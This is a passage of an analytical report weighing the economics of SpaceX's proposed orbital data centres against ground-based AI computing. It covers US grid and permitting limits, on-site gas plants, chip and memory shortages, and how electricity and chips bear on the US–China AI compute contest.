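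At today's launch price, the orbital cluster would cost $10.91 per GPU-hour with spares, so it would lose money at a B200 rent of $8.08. With launch at $200 per kilogram, it would cost $7.33 and make a small profit. If B200 rents have since fallen by the same 14%, to about $6.95, it would lose money even at that launch price. If rents returned to $4.40, even the cluster with AI1's weight would barely break even.

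At a rent of $8.08 an hour, the same chip on the ground would earn a profit of more than $5 an hour. As long as SpaceX can find power for its chips on the ground, it would earn more by keeping them there. High rents therefore strengthen its case for launching a chip only when that chip would otherwise sit unused. Rents would also have to stay high for the satellite's five years in orbit, and large contracts already pay much less than the index. Nishball and colleagues estimate that these contracts pay $12 million to $13 million a year per megawatt, or about $2.70 per GPU-hour for this cluster.

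SpaceX would find it even harder to make a profit at Musk's own low price of $10 per watt a year. In the SemiAnalysis model, the servers alone cost about $9.20 per watt a year, and the whole cluster, including spares, costs about $50. To make money at $10, SpaceX would need much cheaper chips as well as cheaper satellites and launches. It might get cheaper chips by making its own in Terafab, but in 2026 even a ground data centre would lose money at $10, because it costs about $11 per watt a year.

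SpaceX's chief financial officer told investors in October that new computing on the ground pays for itself in less than a year at current rents, TechRadar reported. The investment site TIKR applied Corio's factor of 100 and calculated that payback in orbit could take up to a century. The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if the shares he bets against fall, took Corio's remark to mean a cost of $5 trillion per gigawatt. The SemiAnalysis figures imply that, at $8.08 an hour, the orbital cluster would earn back its purchase price in just under five years at today's launch price and in a little over three at $200 per kilogram. The satellite should last five years, so at today's launch price almost nothing would be left to pay interest.

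SpaceX could accept early losses. Giella cites a report by the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, a climate conference, which says companies may absorb some of the cost to gain experience. SpaceX told investors in its listing documents that orbital data centres might never become commercially viable, TechRadar reported. Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what SpaceX expects.

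### When the costs could meet

| Source | When orbit matches the ground on cost | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2028 or early 2029 | Starship makes launches cheap |
| Nishball and colleagues, "Elon Musk case" | Nearly equal by the early 2030s | Ground construction also stalls after 2028 |
| Semafor, on Google's Suncatcher team | By 2035 | Launch prices keep falling |
| Bain & Company | Mid-2030s | Launch at $50–100 per kg, lighter satellites |
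| Nishball and colleagues, main case | About 2040 | Cheaper launch, radiators and solar panels; repair and radiation solved |
| 凤凰网, on Jeff Bezos | In about 20 years | Costs fall |
| Giella, on Matt Garman | Not in the next 10 to 20 years | Launches become frequent and cheap |
| Elbert and colleagues | No date; 1.1 times the ground at best | Full Starship savings, larger satellites, 5% failures |

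Musk's date is several years earlier than any other in the table. SemiAnalysis's date of 2040 already allows for a lot of progress, and Nishball and colleagues call it an upside case. But they think the first large orbital projects could start around 2030, when computing in orbit might cost only about 30% more than on the ground. BCG's forecast is more pessimistic, partly because launch prices fall only to about $500 per kilogram in its realistic case, although Elbert and colleagues expect them to reach perhaps $100 eventually.

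BCG still thinks orbital data centres could take 10% to 15% of the world's AI data-centre market by 2040, worth $240 billion to $320 billion a year. Some customers would pay more to process satellite images in orbit, or to keep government data off foreign networks. The biggest group would be customers who don't need an immediate answer, though it is less clear why they would pay extra. At Musk's $10 per watt, $320 billion a year would pay for 32 GW in total, less than a sixth of what he wants to add every year.

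Giella reported that Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office expects launches of truly large data centres in the mid-2030s. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* says it seems very unlikely that more than about 10% of new capacity will go into space in the next few years.

The scenario SemiAnalysis named after Musk comes closest to his dates. In it, new data-centre capacity on the ground peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades, while chip factories keep expanding and Terafab adds about a million silicon wafers a month by 2040. Computing in orbit then matches the cost of computing on the ground sooner, partly because building on the ground becomes more expensive.

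With launch at $200 per kilogram, computing on the ground would cost as much as computing in orbit only if electricity cost about $1.75 per kilowatt-hour, 20 times what SemiAnalysis assumes. Companies that build their own generators pay 11 to 17 cents, and even at 17 cents, computing on the ground would cost only about $2.55 per GPU-hour. With a satellite as light as AI1, the break-even electricity price would still be about 60 cents. Musk's dates therefore depend on American companies being unable to get enough new power even if they pay several times today's price.

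## Whether the United States can power AI growth on the ground

The Energy Information Administration's November *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that American power plants will generate a record 4,539 terawatt-hours in 2026. That is an average of 518 GW, or 13 GW more than in 2025. The agency expects growth to slow to 1.2% in 2027, which would add another 6 GW. Growth in both years would be below the 4% that Musk called the maximum at Davos.

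Low growth may reflect low demand rather than a limit on how fast the country can build. Grid operators match generation to demand second by second, so the figures show expected use rather than how much the industry could supply. The EIA attributes part of the slowdown in 2027 to a milder summer. In July it still expected consumption to rise by 3% that year, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). The EIA noted in January that demand had not risen four years in a row since 2007, so for most of that time utilities had little reason to expand.

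US generating capacity is growing, mostly through solar and wind. The EIA expects 72 GW of new solar capacity and 20 GW of new wind capacity over 2026 and 2027. Musk estimates a solar panel's average output by dividing its rating by four or five, which would give the new solar plants an average output of 14 to 18 GW. Wind farms average about a third of their rating, so the new ones would add about 7 GW. Utilities plan to close 13 GW of coal plants over the same period.

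### How much electricity data centres need

The best official estimate of demand is the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report counts the servers that companies have bought or plan to buy, multiplies the number of each type by the power it draws, and adds cooling and other equipment. By its estimate, data centres of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of American electricity. Its main forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%. In average power, that is a rise from 22 GW to 74 GW.

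Smith and colleagues' full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. The biggest uncertainty is how heavily companies will use the servers that answer queries. If these servers run at 30% of capacity instead of 20%, and use more power when idle, the forecast rises to 782 terawatt-hours. Smith and colleagues also assume that the grid can supply every planned server, so their forecast doesn't account for servers that companies can't connect.

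The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the utilities, gives a similar estimate, that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, according to Energy Central. The load will be very uneven. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects that data centres will use 39% to 57% of Virginia's electricity by then. The United States could therefore have enough power overall but too little where companies want to build.

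### Waiting for the grid

Musk's case is strongest on delays. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, another SemiAnalysis study (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), estimated that developers had asked American utilities and grid operators to connect about a terawatt of new load, twice the country's average use. In Texas, developers requested tens of gigawatts every month, but the grid operator had approved just over one gigawatt in a year.

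Many of these requests are for projects that will never be built. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project, and each application needs an engineering study, which delays other applications. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and for 68% of them the developer didn't control the land. The queue therefore exaggerates demand, but the waits are still long. A new power plant can take five years to go from application to operation. In northern Virginia, a data centre can wait seven years for a connection, according to Nishball and colleagues.

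Nishball and colleagues also calculated how much supply American grids have left after covering peak demand and required reserves. This margin shrank from 70 GW in 2021 to 18 GW in 2025. They expect it to disappear in 2027 and become a shortfall of 40 GW by 2030. The grid operator for most of Texas forecasts that it won't have enough power in the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to cover its projected demand.

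Building power plants faster is hard because the equipment is scarce. Turbines for a large gas plant take several years to arrive, and construction then takes about two more. Turbine blades have to survive extreme heat, so manufacturers make them from single crystals of nickel alloy, using metals such as yttrium, whose export China restricts. Transformers need a special steel that only a few companies make.

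Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips*, reports that two large data centres in Santa Clara, Nvidia's home town, were ready before their power supply. Energy experts said the buildings might stand empty for years.

### Local opposition and the November elections

Developers also need permission to build, which became much harder to get in 2026. By June, they had delayed or cancelled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion, according to the research firm Data Center Watch (Fortune, 2026). The firm found as much opposition in the first three months of the year as in all of 2025.

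On 3 November, three days before Musk spoke to Baron, voters in 10 states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 GW, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

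Texas matters most because so many of the largest projects are there. In September, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a tax exemption for data centres whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion.

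Land use, the loss of local control and higher electricity bills are among the reasons for the anger, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). The EIA expects the average household electricity price to rise from 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 to 18.7 cents in 2027. Data centres are only one cause of the increase.

Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, Stanciuc reported. This is probably the best evidence for Musk's claim that data centres on the ground won't be enough, since money can't easily overcome voters' opposition. But restrictions can include higher taxes and water rules as well as bans, and companies can move projects to other states. Delays also have to be compared with the wait for satellites. The Texas legislature could pass the laws Hinojosa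 wants in a session that ends in mid-2027, before SpaceX expects to launch its first Starmind satellite.

### Gas plants on site

Companies can avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own power. In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant for a site in Texas, the largest order of its kind at the time, according to Pandey and colleagues. They counted 12 suppliers that had each won more than 400 MW of such orders in the United States. Some were new to the business. Wärtsilä used to make mainly ship engines, and Boom Supersonic is developing a passenger jet.

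The smaller machines are easier to get than the turbines in a large power plant, although they are also in short supply.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines derived from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Small industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |

These prices and waits are from the end of 2025, when both were rising. An air-pollution permit can take another year or more, even in Texas.

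Nishball and colleagues expect on-site plants to power half of all new AI data-centre capacity by 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025. They confirmed plans for 26 GW by the end of 2030 and thought the real total would be much higher. In a separate count, the research firm Cleanview found that a third of planned data centres would have their own power, mostly from gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

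A data centre with its own gas generators costs $15 million to $20 million per megawatt to build, not counting the computers, compared with $12 million to $15 million for one connected to the grid. In the same SemiAnalysis model, a satellite and its launch cost about $100 million per megawatt in 2026. With a satellite as light as AI1 and launch at $200 per kilogram, that would fall to about $17 million, roughly the same as a data centre with its own generators, though the satellite would need replacing much sooner than the building.

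### The plant at Memphis

The best-known example of on-site power is SpaceX's Memphis plant, which Musk says took about a year to build. According to NetEase, he also told Baron that SpaceX builds a data centre in eight or nine months, while outside contractors take two and a half years.

xAI got started quickly at its first Memphis data centre by renting 16-megawatt gas turbines, small enough to travel on ordinary trucks, and 34 truck-mounted engine units. By the end of 2025 it had more than 500 megawatts of turbines near its data centres, according to Pandey and colleagues. It has also ordered 1,900 megawatts of large turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan.

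Few other companies could copy this, because the rental fleet is small and the turbines in Memphis are already in use. The next hundred gigawatts will have to come from newly manufactured equipment, subject to the delivery times in the table.

Musk also left out the plant's pollution. A gigawatt of small gas turbines running all year emits roughly four to five million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and also nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil-rights organisation NAACP, gave notice that it intended to sue xAI for running turbines in Memphis without air permits. xAI had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't need permits. The county health department gave it a permit for 15 turbines in July. Building across the state line in Mississippi solved xAI's schedule problem, but people in Memphis still live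 near the exhaust.

Orbital data centres would avoid this pollution, apart from what the rockets produce. If companies build the 26 GW of on-site gas generation that SemiAnalysis has confirmed and run it continuously, it would add about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around 2% of American emissions. That is a good argument for considering alternatives to gas, but it supports solar and nuclear power on the ground as much as it supports orbital data centres.

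### Using the grid's spare capacity

Utilities build enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, so a lot of equipment is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that uses less power during those few peak hours can run on existing plants.

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new load this would allow. Using several years of hourly demand records for 22 large grid regions, they calculated how much constant load each region could add if the new users cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed its past peaks. If the new users gave up 0.25% of the electricity they could have used in a year, the country could add 76 GW without building new power plants, as Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* explains. At 1%, it could add 126 GW.

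Giving up 0.25% is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Nishball and colleagues say a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $12 billion to $13 billion a year, so this would cost about $30 million. Waiting a year for a connection would cost 400 times as much. A data centre with batteries or backup generators might not lose any computing.

The 76 GW is also more than the 52 GW that Smith and colleagues expect data centres to add to their average power use between 2024 and 2030. But Norris and colleagues counted power plants and left out the limits of local power lines, which can't deliver some of that capacity. Other new users have since taken some of it. The estimate is best read as an upper limit, and once this capacity is in use, it can't supply further growth.

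Current rules give companies little reason to be flexible about when they use power. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, grid planners assume every large user will draw its full power at the same time, which makes connections slower and more expensive. Power producers can earn money by reducing output when there is too much electricity, but no comparable system rewards large customers for reducing demand when there is too little. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that AI suits such a system better than most computing, because companies can pause training or move queries to another site. Regulators could change the rules much faster than anyone could build 76 GW of power plants.

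### Solar, nuclear and sites abroad

Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine shortage and the emissions. By Musk's rule, a one-gigawatt data centre needs four or five gigawatts of panels, plus roughly 15 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through an average night, and some gas for cloudy weeks. The EIA expects the country to add 40 gigawatts of solar in 2027, enough for eight to ten such data centres if nobody else needed the power. Rogelberg reported that the import taxes Musk complained about at Davos run as high as 3,500% on some equipment from Southeast Asia.

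Nuclear power will help very little before 2030. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, at Palisades, Duane Arnold and Three Mile Island, which together would supply a little over 2 GW. Nishball and colleagues expect small modular reactors at data centres to provide perhaps 1 to 3 GW, and only after 2030. In *The Rise of AI*, the National Center for Energy Analytics says new nuclear plants are five to ten years away and expects gas to meet most of the demand until then.

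American companies can also build abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but warns that grid limits, permitting and local opposition threaten this lead. The Gulf states are offering energy and money to attract developers. Computing there would still earn money for American companies, but it would be under another government's control and, as the war in Iran has shown, within range of a conflict.

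Companies in the United States can spread their computers over many places with some spare power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of the research group's work, includes a design for a 10 GW training run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first. Its December 2025 essay argues that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think.

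### New chips compared with new power

If the United States keeps three-quarters of the 35 to 45 GW of AI chips that Musk expects the world to make in 2027, it will need to power 26 to 34 GW of them.

Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5 times a year. Chips also do about 40% more work per watt each year, so the power that new chips need grows about 1.8 times a year. Applying this recent growth rate to Musk's forecast gives a rough estimate for 2028 of 63 to 80 GW worldwide and 47 to 60 GW in the United States.

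| Added in a year | Power |
|---|---|
| US generation, 2026 (EIA) | 13 GW |
| US generation, 2027 (EIA) | 6 GW |
| US data-centre use, yearly average for 2024–2028 (Smith and colleagues) | 8 GW |
| US data-centre use, yearly average for 2028–2030 (Smith and colleagues) | 11 GW |
| AI chips for the US, 2027, from Musk's forecast | 26–34 GW |
| AI chips for the US, 2028, if the trend continues | 47–60 GW |
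| Musk's goal for orbit | 200 GW |

The first four rows are averages over the year, while the chip figures are for machines running at full power. Even if the chips averaged half of full power, the 2027 machines would add 13 to 17 GW, at least twice the growth in generation that the EIA expects. Some chips made in 2027 won't be running until 2028, which explains part of the gap. For the rest, either the official forecasts are too low or Musk's chip forecast is too high. His figure is at the high end. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that total American AI capacity could pass 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. On Musk's numbers, two years of new chips would reach that.

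SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about powering AI on the ground than the official forecasts are. Nishball and colleagues think data-centre capacity outside China could rise from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, or about 62 GW a year. This includes converted cryptocurrency mines, which should supply 8 GW by 2028, and on-site power plants that nobody has announced yet. That growth would cover all the chips Musk expects in 2027 and roughly the number the trend implies for 2028. The 338 GW total is a best case, and much of the evidence for it comes from one firm that sells its forecasts to the industry. But the Duke study and Epoch AI also give reasons for optimism.

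Musk's 200 GW a year is more than three times this best case, and it would use up the spare capacity estimated in the Duke study in less than five months. He is right that the American grid can't supply it, but getting 200 GW of chips would be an even harder problem.

### Chips are the tighter limit

Musk forecast at Davos that chips would soon pile up for lack of electricity. Two months later, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported that AI companies wanted to install more machines but could not get the chips.

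The worst shortage is at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In 2026 the main AI chip designs all moved to its N3 process, which had mostly served phones and laptops. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Until now, TSMC could make more AI chips by shifting production lines from phone chips. Once AI has 86% of N3 output, giving it the remaining 14% would increase its supply by only 16%, so further growth will have to come from new factories or newer processes.

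TSMC can't expand quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free halls where chips are made. It has to build new ones, install the machines and then spend months getting each manufacturing step to work reliably. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years.

Memory is scarce for the same reason. AI chips need stacks of fast memory called HBM, which takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. Nishball and colleagues expect AI to use about 70% of the silicon wafers for both kinds of memory in 2027, up from 12% in 2023.

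Nishball and colleagues conclude that data centres will be ready faster than chips in 2027 and 2028, with tens of gigawatts to spare. They also forecast that the grid's own spare capacity will run out in 2027 and that companies will have to pay more for each new source of power. But several competing industries can supply that power, while only a few companies can make the chips. The chip shortage might ease between 2032 and 2034, when new factories in Arizona and Japan reach full production.

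Moving AI computing to orbit would not relieve a chip shortage, because a satellite needs the same chips as a data centre. Satellites also have to carry more spare chips than data centres do, so as long as chips are the limit, launching them would leave the world with slightly less working AI than powering them on the ground.

Musk's answer to this is Terafab, which at full output is planned to make a million wafers a month, about two-thirds of what TSMC makes today. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing takes 354,000 wafers, counting processors, memory and packaging. At that rate, Terafab would supply about 34 GW a year, not the terawatt Musk has announced, and adding 200 GW a year would take six factories of that size. Fewer would be needed if chips used more power per square centimetre of silicon, but that figure would have to rise about thirtyfold for one Terafab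 to supply a terawatt a year.

Electricity could become the main limit again in the 2030s, once more chip factories open and companies have used up the easiest sites and the spare capacity on the grid. Starmind would be most useful then, if SpaceX has brought its costs down. That is several years later than the schedule Musk gave Baron.

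## Whether electricity or chips decide the contest with China

Musk told The Economist in July that electricity is the bottleneck for AI outside China, and chips are the bottleneck inside it. If he is right about both, the country that ends its shortage first will win. But whether electricity or chips decide the contest also depends on what the two countries are competing for.

### What it means to compete

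Musk meant wealth when he spoke to Baron, and AI companies' revenue is one rough guide to that. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This probably understates China's gain, because many of its best models are free to download. A Chinese factory that uses a free model to raise its output makes China richer without adding to any AI company's sales.

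If competing means having the best model, the American lead is short. Musk told The Economist that Anthropic's Fable was still clearly the smartest model, but that Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot had released the week before, was catching up fast. He also believed Anthropic had a more advanced version ready in February, which would put the best Chinese model in July at least five months behind the best American one. The News International reported that American companies accuse Chinese firms of using American technology and data to train their models, which Beijing denies. If the companies are right, copying helps Chinese firms follow closely but would not help them take the lead.

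China could also win by having more people use its models. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that open models needing little compute are gaining users. People run these models on their own machines or rent them from a local company, so a Chinese model can spread around the world without China having many chips or much electricity.

The American lead is largest in total compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Musk connects this lead to wealth in his argument to Baron. Total compute is also where electricity and chips matter most.

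### How much electricity China has

Musk said on CCTV that China generates more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined. This is true on the usual meanings of "Europe", but false if Russia is included. Pew Research Center's *Electricity generation has grown much more quickly in Asia than elsewhere* lists 2025 figures from the energy think tank Ember. China generated 10,578 terawatt-hours, compared with 9,394 for the United States, the European Union and India combined. Adding the rest of Europe except Russia brings that total to 10,502, less than 1% below China's. Including Russia brings it to 11,695.

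China is also adding more electricity than the United States, even in a slow year. It used 8,944 terawatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, up 3.7%, according to the National Energy Administration's (国家能源局) *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). That is an average of about 1,230 GW, or 44 GW more than a year earlier. American generation should grow by 13 GW in 2026. The world's data centres used 70 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. China's total use grew by more than four times that amount in those ten months.

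Another official series shows slower growth. Output from China's large power producers rose 1.8% over the same ten months and fell 2.1% in October, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家统计局：10月份规上工业发电量7940亿千瓦时 同比下降2.1%* (2026). This series leaves out small producers, such as homes and businesses with rooftop solar panels, which probably explains most of the difference.

China is building much more generating capacity than these figures show it needed. Its capacity grew 9.7% a year from 2010 to 2025, compared with 1.7% for the United States, according to *Chinas Stromerzeugungskapazität übersteigt erstmals vier Terawatt* (2026), on the Chinese government portal China.org.cn. China took eight years to go from one terawatt to two, but only about two years to go from three to four. By the end of October it had 4.16 terawatts, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%*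 (2026).

That is about 410 GW of new capacity in a year, roughly 185 GW of it solar and 120 GW wind. If the new solar panels average a fifth to a quarter of their rated output and the wind farms a third, they would supply around 80 GW on average. The other 100 GW or so is mainly coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric. If those plants ran at full power all the time, China's new capacity would supply about 180 GW on average, close to the 200 GW a year that Musk wants to put in orbit. In practice it would supply less, because dams depend on rainfall and China keeps some coal plants mainly as a reserve.

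China also has a lot of spare capacity. Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026) gives the record peak demand as 1,551 GW, on 14 July, when China had more than 4,000 GW of capacity. The comparison overstates China's spare capacity, since solar panels produce nothing at night, but without any solar or wind China would still have had about 2,090 GW, 35% more than the peak. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told the newspaper that power companies had enough leeway, citing their plants' low running hours. The average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of the year, a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year before. Part of that fall comes from the growing share of solar and wind, which never run all day.

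China uses very little of this electricity for data centres. Internet data services used 89 terawatt-hours in the ten months, according to China's National Energy Administration (国家能源局). This was 41% more than a year earlier, but only 1% of the total and less than electric vehicle charging used. US data centres already used 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024. The Chinese category may not cover every data centre, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something other than electricity is holding Chinese AI back.

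Low electricity prices would help China much less than a plentiful supply would. In the SemiAnalysis cost model, electricity makes up about 8% of the cost of computing on the ground, so even free power would save a Chinese company little. The company would also need more power for the same work because its chips are less efficient.

### How many chips China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips, which is probably one reason it is half the 10% that Epoch AI gives for all compute in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for China are lower bounds, because they cover only systems that researchers could verify. But China's true share would have to be several times the estimate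 to threaten the American lead.

Most of China's future supply of AI chips depends on Huawei, which designs the country's leading ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output would equal the computing power of 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, while Nvidia's would equal that of 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Other Chinese firms also make AI chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts deliveries by all Chinese makers at 1.65 million, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone in 2025. But the Nvidia figure also leaves out its rivals' chips, including Google's TPUs.

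Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip output. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, stacked memory that is scarce everywhere and that China has only begun to make. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory. About 430,000 more use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

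Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100 and less than a sixth that of Nvidia's B300. The gap with the B300 is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that the version of the Ascend with HBM costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. When a model generates an answer, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the Huawei chip may be fairly good value for serving users. Huawei also connects 384 chips into a single system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, which partly makes up for the weakness of each chip.

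Software reduces this advantage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unreliable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. But Hugging Face reports that Chinese chips are starting to be useful for training as well.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, makes the stronger claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures suggest that increasing Huawei's 2026 output about 33-fold would be enough, even if Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold in 2027. That is still far more than Huawei is likely to achieve, so the think tank's conclusion holds even though its number looks wrong.

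Musk himself used to put chips first, in his remark to Ted Cruz about chip factories. The News International reported the remark in September 2026, but The Economist's interviewer had noted in July that the Cruz interview was from 2025. Musk therefore had at least ten months to change his mind before he spoke to Baron.

### What the export controls do

American export controls limit China's supply of chips, and the controls on chipmaking machines do the most lasting damage. The United States and its allies don't let China buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, therefore fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, blames these controls for China's inability to make AI chips in large numbers.

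The controls on finished chips have changed more often. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which does as much arithmetic as an H100 but has more memory. The US government approved sales to ten large Chinese firms in May 2026, but the deals stalled because Beijing had not cleared them, according to Forkast. Beijing wants to support Chinese chipmakers but also to keep its AI companies competitive, according to Tom's Hardware. By holding up the H200 sales, Beijing has kept those AI companies short of chips.

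Smuggling weakens the controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

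Until recently, Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), says that since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect 13 days after Musk spoke to Baron. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If other Chinese labs slowed down as much, the gap between Chinese and American models would grow. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, and the effect will depend on how many licences Washington grants and how well it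 checks who is renting.

### How much electricity makes up for weaker chips

A country's AI compute is the power its chips draw multiplied by the computing they do per watt. A country with less efficient chips can match another if it has enough chips and the extra electricity to run them.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that its computers draw 170 megawatts. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. An Nvidia GB300 rack has 72 chips, each equal to about 3.4 H100s, and draws 140 kilowatts, so it provides about 1,740 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 3.6 times as much computing for the same electricity.

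| New AI compute | H100-equivalents | Power with GB300 racks | Power with Horinger's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 0.5 GW | 1.8 GW |
| Nvidia's 2026 output | 23 million | 13 GW | 48 GW |
| Nvidia's 2028 output, at recent growth rates | 144 million | 42 GW | 154 GW |

The power figures leave out cooling. The last row assumes that both companies' chips do 40% more work per watt each year and that Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold each year, the recent rate for the whole market according to Epoch AI.

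China could run every chip Huawei makes in 2026 on 1.8 GW, about 4% of this year's growth in the country's electricity use. Building more power plants would not increase its AI computing capacity until it had more chips.

If China could get all the chips it wanted, its electricity would start to matter. If both countries gave all of this year's growth in electricity to AI, China's 44 GW would run about 21 million H100-equivalents and America's 13 GW about 23 million. China's extra electricity would nearly make up for its weaker chips. It could then pull ahead by using its spare capacity, or the new power plants it is building beyond what it needs. Matching Nvidia's 2028 output would take about 154 GW, and China's latest year of construction could supply at most about 180 GW.

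But the efficiency gap may widen. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. If that were true of all AI work, China, using the chips it has at Horinger, would need about 20 times as much electricity as the United States to do the same work. Companies usually quote such figures for the most favourable tasks, so the long-term trend of 40% a year is a safer guide. Horinger's chips are also older than the Ascend 950, so Huawei may have made up some of the difference.

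Weaker chips also cost more per unit of computing power. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. The 16-chip cluster in the SemiAnalysis model costs about $26,000 per H100-equivalent on the ground. China would therefore spend roughly three times as much on the same compute, even with electricity to spare. Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 near Memphis, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre.

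### Musk's forecast for Chinese chips

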